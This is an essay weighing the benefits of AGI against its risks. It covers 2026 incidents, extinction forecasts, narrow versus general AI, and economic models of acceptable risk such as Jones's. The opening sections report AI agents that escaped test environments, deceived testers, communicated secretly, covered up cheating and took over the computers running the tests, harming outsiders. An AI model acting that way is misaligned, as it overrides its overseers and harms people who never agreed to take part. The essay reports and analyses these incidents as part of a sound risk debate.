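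AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on deliberately rather than through a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's first search had found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. Such different rates suggest that how often agents escape depends heavily on the model and the set-up, and that no single figure describes it.

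The most alarming case involved agents that OpenAI was testing with its usual safeguards switched off. They communicated secretly through message boards, broke into outside databases, covered up their cheating and gained control of the computers running the test. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses the case, which is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

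The agents probably couldn't have succeeded anyway. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived people. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR thinks these agents are far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

The main reason to think current models are safe is that they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* judged catastrophic harm from misalignment unlikely. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far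 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

Models that are safe only because they are too weak to do serious harm won't stay safe if they keep improving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub thought most models of the time were pretty well aligned but was very worried about later ones.

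### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think such worries misjudge how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to become about as important as electricity, but over decades, because people adopt new methods slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish what an AI can do from how much power people give it, which firms can limit through audits, restricted permissions and emergency shut-offs even if alignment fails. An AI that badly misread its instructions would also fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

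Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which fits this picture. AI laboratories fit it less well, because they can give their newest agents difficult work long before any customer adopts them. The agents that broke into outside systems did so during tests. An AI might also do well at minor jobs because it knew people were watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

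Writers in Breakthrough Journal argue that every high-profile incident came from a test designed to push models to their limits, much as test pilots push a prototype. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and worry more about what people will do with AI. They think the agents in the Hugging Face incident had no will of their own. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous amounts of computing power and a poorly secured environment. This explanation may well be right, but it describes nearly the same mechanism that Christiano fears, which doesn't require consciousness or malice. The comparison with test pilots is also imperfect, because they fly where a crash will hurt few bystanders, whereas some of these tests affected outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part.

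### How likely is disaster?

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and they answered well before the discoveries and incidents of 2026.

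In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues had specialists debate superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Months of discussion in 2022 hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in November 2026. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the odds will be much better than that, but still considers the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

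These estimates cover different events over different periods, so nobody should average them. Christiano says that he has no quantitative model and no comparable past cases, and that anyone's number is a subjective opinion. Weather forecasters improve because they soon find out whether it rained, but nobody gets that feedback about extinction. Being an expert in building AI also doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting its effects on civilisation. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

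None of this shows that the risk is small. An estimate of 0.38% needs as much justification as one of 50%, and anyone weighing AGI's benefits against its dangers has to take both estimates into account.

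## Would existing tools and narrower AI be enough?

The case for AGI is weaker if people can get most of what they want without it. Those who think so may mean that existing technology could meet everyone's basic needs if people shared it, that today's AI would be enough if people used it better, or that new narrow AI could bring most of what AGI promises. These claims need different evidence, and it's quite possible to accept one and reject the others. (In 1949 some of the US government's scientific advisers argued against the hydrogen bomb partly on the ground that existing atomic bombs were enough.)

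### Sharing what already exists

Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, estimate that a decent life, including food, housing, health care, schooling and transport, requires at least about 22 gigajoules of energy per person per year. The world average is 55, or 2.5 times as much, and the ratio for raw materials is similar. But because consumption is unequal, a world average of 22 would leave many people below the minimum. The researchers calculate that for the poorest tenth of every country to reach the minimum at present levels of inequality, the world average would have to be 43 gigajoules, which is still less than the world uses now.

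Much of this energy is not used where it is most needed. Half of all countries use too little to give everyone a decent life. In 2015, India needed an average of 38 gigajoules per person a year and used 17, though its use has grown since. Consumption was rising four times as fast in countries that already had enough as in those that did not. At those rates, at least one country in five would still fall short in 2100.

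*How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024) estimates that 8.5 billion people could live decently on 30% of the energy and resources the world uses now. Jason Hickel worked on both studies, so they aren't independent. But another group's modelling, described in IIASA's *Ending poverty without compromising climate goals*, also concludes that the world can provide decent living standards for everyone while meeting its climate targets. These studies calculate what is physically possible, but according to *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, no country yet achieves good social outcomes without exceeding its share of what the planet can sustain.

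*Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) compares 137 low- and middle-income countries with 23 rich ones that have strong health systems. It covers 61 conditions, such as measles, appendicitis and diabetes, for which ordinary medical care makes a large difference. If the poorer countries had done as well as the rich ones, 15.6 million fewer people would have died in 2016, more than a quarter of all deaths worldwide that year. Public health measures could have prevented about 7 million of those deaths by keeping people from falling ill, and good medical care could have prevented the other 8.6 million.

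Children account for many such deaths. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) covers deaths before the age of five in 2024 and reports that proven, cheap measures could have prevented most of them. Rich countries also fail to use what they have. OECD's *Avoidable mortality preventable and treatable* counts more than 3 million deaths among people under 75 in 36 countries in 2023 that better prevention or treatment could have avoided. According to the World Bank's *Tracking SDG7* (2026), 655 million people still have no electricity, more than a century after engineers learned how to supply it.

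Sharing existing tools is harder than it sounds. Kruk and colleagues estimate that 5 million of the 8.6 million people whom good care could have saved did get medical care, but it was too poor to save them. India paid more than 50 million women to give birth in clinics or hospitals, but survival among mothers and newborns didn't improve. Many of the clinics lacked staff who could handle complications. Expertise is therefore part of what poor countries lack, and supporters of AGI hope to make it cheap. An AI adviser could help a nurse recognise a dangerous labour, though somebody would still have to perform the caesarean.

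The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worries that the promise of AGI makes political failures look like technical ones. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that people aren't set up to solve climate change together but AGI might solve it. The institute replies that climate change needs political will, international cooperation and material help for people who have lost their homes. Schmidt's argument has some merit, because a good enough invention can make up for a political failure. Cheap solar panels, which didn't require AGI, have spread even where governments did little about the climate. Wider access to existing tools has also worked before. Child deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but according to WHO the decline slowed sharply after 2015, although the vaccines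 and treatments still existed.

Even perfect sharing of existing tools would leave out much of what people hope to get from AGI. No existing tool can halt ageing or cure Alzheimer's disease. *Spatial Differences in Avoidable Mortality Across 581 European Districts, 2002–2019* lists Alzheimer's, pancreatic cancer and severe congenital anomalies among the causes of death that medicine cannot yet prevent or treat well enough for them to count as avoidable. According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), about 45% of the healthy life that the world loses to illness, injury and early death is due to risks that people could in principle change, such as high blood pressure, smoking and polluted air. Doctors can treat some of the rest, but a large part of it can't be treated without new discoveries. Existing technology could probably meet everyone's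 basic needs, but that is a fairly low standard, since it would still leave diseases such as dementia without a cure.

### Using today's AI better

People are still learning to use the AI they have. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164 of computing per attempt. When the experimenters let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and a cost of $13. Ten attempts at one chore is a small sample, but if other uses of AI are similar, existing models could do far more than they do now.

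Some users seem to feel that AI is already clever enough. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that people "mostly have enough artificial intelligence" and would like "some artificial wisdom" instead. The complaint was that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants. This is a reason to stop pursuing raw ability and to keep developing new models, since making Astra wiser would require a new model.

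A bigger difficulty is that people can't easily tell what they would give up by stopping at existing AI. Someone who decided in 2023 that AI was good enough would have settled for GPT-4 and missed the mathematical proofs and cheap physics calculations of 2026 without knowing it. Today's models may also be a poor place to stop. They haven't produced a cure for dementia, and nobody knows whether using them better would.

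Stopping at today's AI would also keep the dangers of current models, including their tendency to cheat. If AGI has already arrived, as Jensen Huang thinks, keeping today's AI means keeping AGI, which is not what most people who say existing tools are enough have in mind.

### The case for narrower AI

The most ambitious claim is that new narrow AI could bring most of the medicine, wealth and knowledge that people expect from AGI. Harris (2026), in *Do We Really Need AGI and ASI?*, asks whether an AI really needs to know about Shakespeare to cure cancer. This is a good question, but answering it would leave most of the harder ones open.

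Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about the dangers of AI, made the argument at more length in 2023. He thinks the public debate offers a false choice between building AGI, which could bring an amazing future but might destroy the world, and never fulfilling humanity's potential. He argues that nearly all technical progress so far has come from specialised inventions. Cars and planes each do one kind of job, but both would have amazed anyone in the seventeenth century. He expects specialised AI to continue this progress with self-driving cars, automated factories and cures for most diseases. His favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which he thought would do more good than the language models that were getting most of the attention.

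He also thinks narrow AI is much easier to control, because a system like AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself and so has no reason to seek power or resist being switched off. He accepts that a single superintelligence could do things that no collection of narrow systems could, and that building many specialised systems might cost more. He would accept these drawbacks until somebody can prove that a more general system is safe.

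Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow some AI that isn't narrow. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, was highly capable but narrow. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but can do nothing else, and a small language model is general but neither very capable nor independent. Aguirre considers systems like these the least worrying. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he would allow them under careful management. He would forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

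Aguirre calls everything short of that combination "tool AI". Tools can be dangerous too, and he compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead, he argues that tools could give humanity "(almost) everything" it wants. The world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, so AI can help them without replacing them. He admits that "immortality and the cure to all diseases" would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. But neither he nor von Wendt estimates the delay, which could be five years or a hundred.

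### A narrow system that works

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that narrow AI can do good. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The AI was used to decide whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and to help the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

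Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms were no more common, since 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear in both groups. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that screening missed and that turned up later, either between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not much worse than screening without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, or roughly one extra cancer for every 700 women screened.

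The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died, and screening can find cancers that would never have done any harm. But most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early probably helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, found the strongest evidence of benefit from AI that flags findings in images or during procedures in breast screening and colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel). Both uses have been tested in randomised trials.

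This is an impressive result for a system that can only read mammograms, and such a system poses no risk of taking over the world. But it improved a job that radiologists already did, and didn't discover a treatment or explain why some tumours spread. The trial therefore supports von Wendt's view that narrow AI is useful and easy to control much more than it supports his hope that narrow AI could cure most diseases. AlphaFold is better evidence for that hope because it gives biologists knowledge they would otherwise lack, though developing a drug takes much more than knowing a protein's shape.

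### Can AI stay narrow and still compete?

General models now do work that people used to think needed specialized ones, and robotics is a surprising example. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, briefly came first on RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of models that companies had built specially for robots. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine general models on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid robot that the models controlled. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. According to Laurente-Ticong, it never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or working at a conveyor belt. If one general model can learn all this, building a separate system for each job starts to look wasteful.

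The same test also shows what general models can't yet do. None of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once, although Artificial Analysis had told them it was fragile. A separate controller, which is narrow AI or something like it, kept the robot upright. Astra's first place on RoboDojo is also less impressive than it sounds, because a slightly different mix of tasks could have put another model first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly on those that needed precise movement, where specialised models were better.

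So specialised systems still have a place in robotics, at least for now, but they have lost ground in mathematics, where general models like Claude have produced the most famous results. That loss is a serious problem for von Wendt's proposal. It is less serious for Aguirre's, which would allow a model to be both general and clever as long as it isn't very autonomous. The physics calculations that Astra did so well needed no autonomy beyond answering a question. Much of what AI achieved in 2026 might have been possible with tools in Aguirre's sense.

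But companies now sell agents because they work unsupervised. Some of the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were general, highly skilled in some areas and fairly autonomous, so they seem close to what Aguirre would forbid. His plan may once have meant not taking the next step in development, but now it probably means taking some autonomy away from existing systems.

### Systems made of narrow parts

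Narrow systems can also become general when engineers link them together. Von Wendt himself warns that a network of narrow AIs might behave like an AGI that nobody had decided to build. In robotics, for example, Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that an AI agent can now use any digital tool, and may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet. If so, making each tool narrow offers little protection, because a general agent could use them all.

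Aguirre recommends combining systems, provided that people can follow what the parts are doing and make the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, he wants its makers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do in other industries where failures kill people. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. So far, programmers can prove such things only for short programs and simple properties. But Aguirre expected AI to make much longer proofs possible, and the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests he was right. Deciding what to prove may be harder, because although an off-switch can be defined precisely, nobody knows how to define "does no serious harm" in a way that a computer could check.

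### Who would choose the questions?

Narrow AI works on problems people give it, so people with only narrow AI might not know which questions to ask or which systems to build. AlphaFold could predict protein structures because biologists had spent decades establishing that the problem mattered and collecting examples. A defender of narrow AI can reply that people are already good at choosing what to work on. An AGI only as intelligent as a person wouldn't choose much better questions than a person does, and a superintelligence that chose better ones would also be more dangerous.

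The evidence from theoretical physics mostly favours that reply, since AI agents there have been much better at calculating than at picking problems. But people are slow and few, so if AI does every calculation in an afternoon, the supply of good questions will limit how fast science moves. A million AGIs might supply more of them, even if each were no better than an ordinary scientist. Aguirre answers that the world already has millions of people "whose genius AI can help bring out". Perhaps it does, but it has had such people for some time and still has no cure for Alzheimer's.

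### What buyers want

Companies also have a financial reason to prefer general systems. They can sell a mammogram reader only to clinics, but they can sell a general AI worker to nearly everyone. Aguirre thinks companies are pursuing AGI to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which they could do by replacing workers instead of helping them. The AI Now Institute says the promise of AGI also keeps investors paying for ever larger data centres. Even if narrow AI could meet most human needs, companies might not build enough of it.

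Governments could change those incentives. Aguirre proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, which means they would have to pay even if they had been careful, and shielding the makers of safer tools from that liability. Governments could also fund narrow systems with large public benefits, as they fund other research that companies neglect, though it is uncertain whether they would. Profit is a poor guide to what people need, since a vaccine for a poor country may save more lives than a chatbot and earn far less.

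### Counting only what AGI adds

It is fairer to compare a world where AGI goes well with the best alternative people could really choose, which might include better health care, better use of existing AI and new tools like AlphaFold. Supporters of AGI often compare it with today's world instead, which gives AGI credit for improvements that people could have made without it.

The highest acceptable risk from AGI can depend heavily on how much we could achieve without it. In the toy calculation, suppose a successful AGI would make the world 50% better than it is now. If the alternative were today's world, with no risk of extinction, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. If existing technology and narrower AI could make the world 40% better without AGI, then AGI would improve on the alternative only from 1.4 to 1.5, and the limit would fall to 1 − 1.4/1.5, or about 7%.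 If they could make the world only 10% better, the limit would be about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether Aguirre's "almost everything" is right.

The alternative has its own dangers, since narrow AI could help somebody design a virus, and any such danger raises the limit a little. The alternative also has to be one that people would carry out. If governments won't pay to deliver measles vaccine in a world without AGI, the resulting deaths count against that world. They also count against the world with AGI, unless there is reason to think AGI would get the vaccine delivered. It is unfair to compare AGI at its best with politics as usual, or AGI at its worst with a world that shares its tools perfectly.

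Timing matters in the same way. If AGI would produce a cure for dementia in ten years, and scientists with narrower tools would need twenty-five, then the benefit of AGI is fifteen extra years of cures, not the cure of every future case.

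## How much risk of extinction could the benefits justify?

The toy calculation assumed that AGI would make the world 10% or 50% better. Economists have tried to derive such figures from what money and longer life are worth to people, which lets them estimate the highest acceptable risk, or risk cut-off. The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. His cut-offs range from near zero to near 100%, depending mostly on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already fairly rich and whether AI also helps them live longer.

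### When to switch the AI off

Jones first imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like and then switch off. While it runs, everyone's consumption (what they spend on living) grows at a rate *g* per year, and each year carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption *c* has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors' consumption stays constant forever after. The best *T* maximises e^(−δ*T*)*u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming *c*.

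Setting the derivative to zero gives *gcu*′(*c*) = δ*u*(*c*), which rearranges to

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*) = *g*/δ.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If a statistical life is worth the usual $10 million and a 40-year-old has another 40 years to live, each year is worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6 today.

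Suppose *g* is 10% and δ is 1%. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% in every later year, but carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. Each of those years is worth six times its consumption (*v* = 6), so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger than the loss, so people should keep the AI running. As they get richer, *v* rises, because an extra dollar matters less and a year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop when *v* reaches 10%/1%, or 10.

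How much richer that makes them depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With γ = 1, called logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption counts as 1, then *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* = e⁴, or about 55 times today's consumption. Growing that much at 10% a year takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

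With γ = 2, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Then *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* = 11/7, so people should stop once they are 57% richer. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

If δ is 2% instead, people should stop when *v* reaches 5, and it is already 6. Another year of AI would gain them 10% and lose them 12%, so they should switch it off at once under either value of γ. Doubling the yearly risk cuts the best period of use under logarithmic utility from 40 years to none. Jones says that his values of δ are "completely made up", so readers shouldn't treat the 40 years as advice.

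The model also overstates the case for using AI by assuming that the economy stops growing when people turn it off. TomHoulden (2024), in a forum post also titled *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI. In one version, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes it best not to use AI at all. This makes less difference when growth with AI is very fast, because people are then so rich by the time they stop that another 2% a year hardly matters.

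### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

Jones's second model has no switch. People either adopt AI for good, facing a single risk of extinction at the start, or never adopt it. As in the toy calculation, the cut-off is

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if all goes well),

and nobody has to guess δ to calculate it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Together, deaths and discounting make each year count 2% less than the one before.

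With γ = 2, a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7, so unlimited consumption from the start would give a total of 7/0.02 = 350. Finite consumption *c* reduces each year's value by 1/*c*. At 2% growth, these reductions add up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, they add up to only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7, so the cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI makes consumption infinite on the first day, the total is the full 350, and the cut-off is still only 7.1%.

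Suppose AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. Each year then counts only 1.5% less than the one before. The total with 10% growth becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, which raises the cut-off to 29%.

| What AI brings if all goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

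When γ = 2, a year of life can hold at most 7 units of welfare, and the average American already gets 6, so even infinite wealth could add only one more per year. Longer life adds whole years, each worth 6 or 7 units. As Jones puts it, lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both affect whether people are alive. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the same formula would give a cut-off of 26%, so nearly all of the 29% comes from longer life.

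If this is right, medicine is a much stronger argument for accepting a large risk than wealth is. But if people without AGI would get the same treatments 25 years later, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 14% instead of 29%. In the model, the death rate also falls on the first day, which leaves no time for clinical trials.

The median superforecaster's forecast of disaster, 0.38%, and the median AI specialist's, 3%, are both below the 4.9% cut-off, and the 5% from the big survey of AI researchers is just above it. All three are far below the 29% cut-off, but Christiano's figure of roughly 50% for a takeover, if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, is well above it. The comparison is rough, but someone who accepts the survey's 5% could favour or oppose building AI, depending on whether they expect it to halve the death rate.

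### How fast does money lose its value?

Jones leans towards γ of 2 or more, as does much of the economic literature. One of his reasons is that with γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds "unappealing". Rejecting a value of γ because it leads to an unappealing conclusion weakens the claim that the model supports caution.

*Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2025) gives evidence for lower values of γ, based on how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. In the studies Lashkari cites, a 10% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 5 to 10%, which implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. If γ is 0.5, people in Jones's first model should never switch the AI off, whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%. Welfare would eventually grow by almost 5% a year, faster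 than the chance of survival shrinks, so expected welfare would keep rising while extinction became practically certain.

Hardly anyone would accept that gamble, so γ probably varies with wealth. Studies of what people pay for safety compare incomes that exist today, so they provide very little evidence about how much someone 55 times as rich as an American would value getting even richer.

The formula for γ = 2 gives implausible results at low levels of consumption. Since 7 − 1/*c* is negative when *c* is below 1/7, it implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly consider their lives worth living. Jones calibrates the model to an average American, and he points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk for it. A cut-off for the whole world might therefore be higher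 than 4.9%, though whether anyone may take the gamble on everyone's behalf is a separate question.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a similar method in *The Economics of p(doom)* but reach far more cautious conclusions. (*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) They compare 30% growth if an AI takes over the economy with 1.75% growth if none does, and discount the future by 3% a year. The cut-off is 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5, their preferred value. It falls to about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

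Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid AI of this kind unless it were almost completely safe. This conclusion depends heavily on their choice to set zero welfare at bare subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount, which would mean an American could subsist on about a dollar a year. On that scale, when risk aversion is 1.5, people already have 99.5% of all the welfare that money could ever bring, so growth could add too little to justify more than a tiny risk of extinction.

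The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. An American living on $40,000 a year would have to value one year of life at $17 million, which is more than US agencies think a whole life is worth. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but fit welfare to Jones's figure of 6, the cut-off rises from 0.28% to about 16%, or to about 8% with a risk aversion of 2. Jones's calibration is better because it starts from what people pay to avoid dying.

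Growiec and Prettner do improve on Jones in another way, by allowing for later disasters. An AI might start out well aligned and then resist correction when people discover that they gave it the wrong goals, or its economy might slowly produce a lethal side effect. They find that a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 should never build the AI if the yearly danger keeps rising with consumption. In Jones's second model, by contrast, anyone who survives the first day is safe from AI forever.

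### What is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, the highest acceptable risk matters less than how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10% of income a year, counting only the people alive today. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when faced with a death rate of about 0.3%.

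Spending may not reduce the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9%. If Jones also counted future people, as many as are alive today, the baseline share would rise to 29.5%. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP would be more than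 $310 billion a year.

However, the 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $100,000. Spending that share would cost each American about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade, but at $10 million a life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to come from a units error. The equations in the March 2025 draft count ten years of reduced consumption as one, but count the remaining years of life in full. If all ten years are counted, the optimal spending in the same baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the optimal share is about 8% of GDP a year.

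So Jones's case for very large spending holds only if the risk is several per cent or there is a cheaper way to reduce it. Many researchers think the risk is that high. The first few billion dollars of safety research would also plausibly do much more good per dollar than the last few trillion, and the baseline barely accounts for this.

Governments usually spend far less than this on preventing extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on learning to deflect asteroids, which lowered the chance of one wiping out Americans over ten years by about 12 in a million. That implies about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones would use over that period. Perhaps people don't think extinction is as bad as the sum of all the deaths. Chevalier also suggests that they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge,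 and that each country may hope others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. If either is right, the low spending is a poor guide to what preventing extinction is worth. She accepts Jones's main point that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

### Is extinction just eight billion deaths?

Both of Jones's models value death at zero. This is harmless, because only the gap between living and dying matters, and Jones fits that gap to what people pay for safety. A bigger problem is that people might survive an AI catastrophe, such as the extreme concentration of power that Lashkari mentions. If a takeover left everybody alive with half the welfare they would have had without AI, Jones's risk cut-off for fast growth would rise from 4.9% to about 9%. If it left them worse off than dead, the cut-off would fall.

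Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. But if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could mourn the dead, raise their children and continue their work, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently, and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs.

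Not everyone accepts averaging over probabilities this uncertain, either. Lashkari suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, which in its strictest form means choosing the option that works out best under the worst plausible probability. If a 50% risk is plausible, this rule would forbid AGI at every cut-off in the table for γ = 2. But the rule would also have to be applied to the dangers of a world without AGI, which are uncertain too.

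### Do future people count?

On a person-affecting view, a choice should be judged only by its effects on people who exist. Jones's second model fits this view quite well. If we ignore all births and assume that living people discount their own futures by 1% a year, the cut-offs are exactly the same as before, at 4.9%, 7.1% and 29%.

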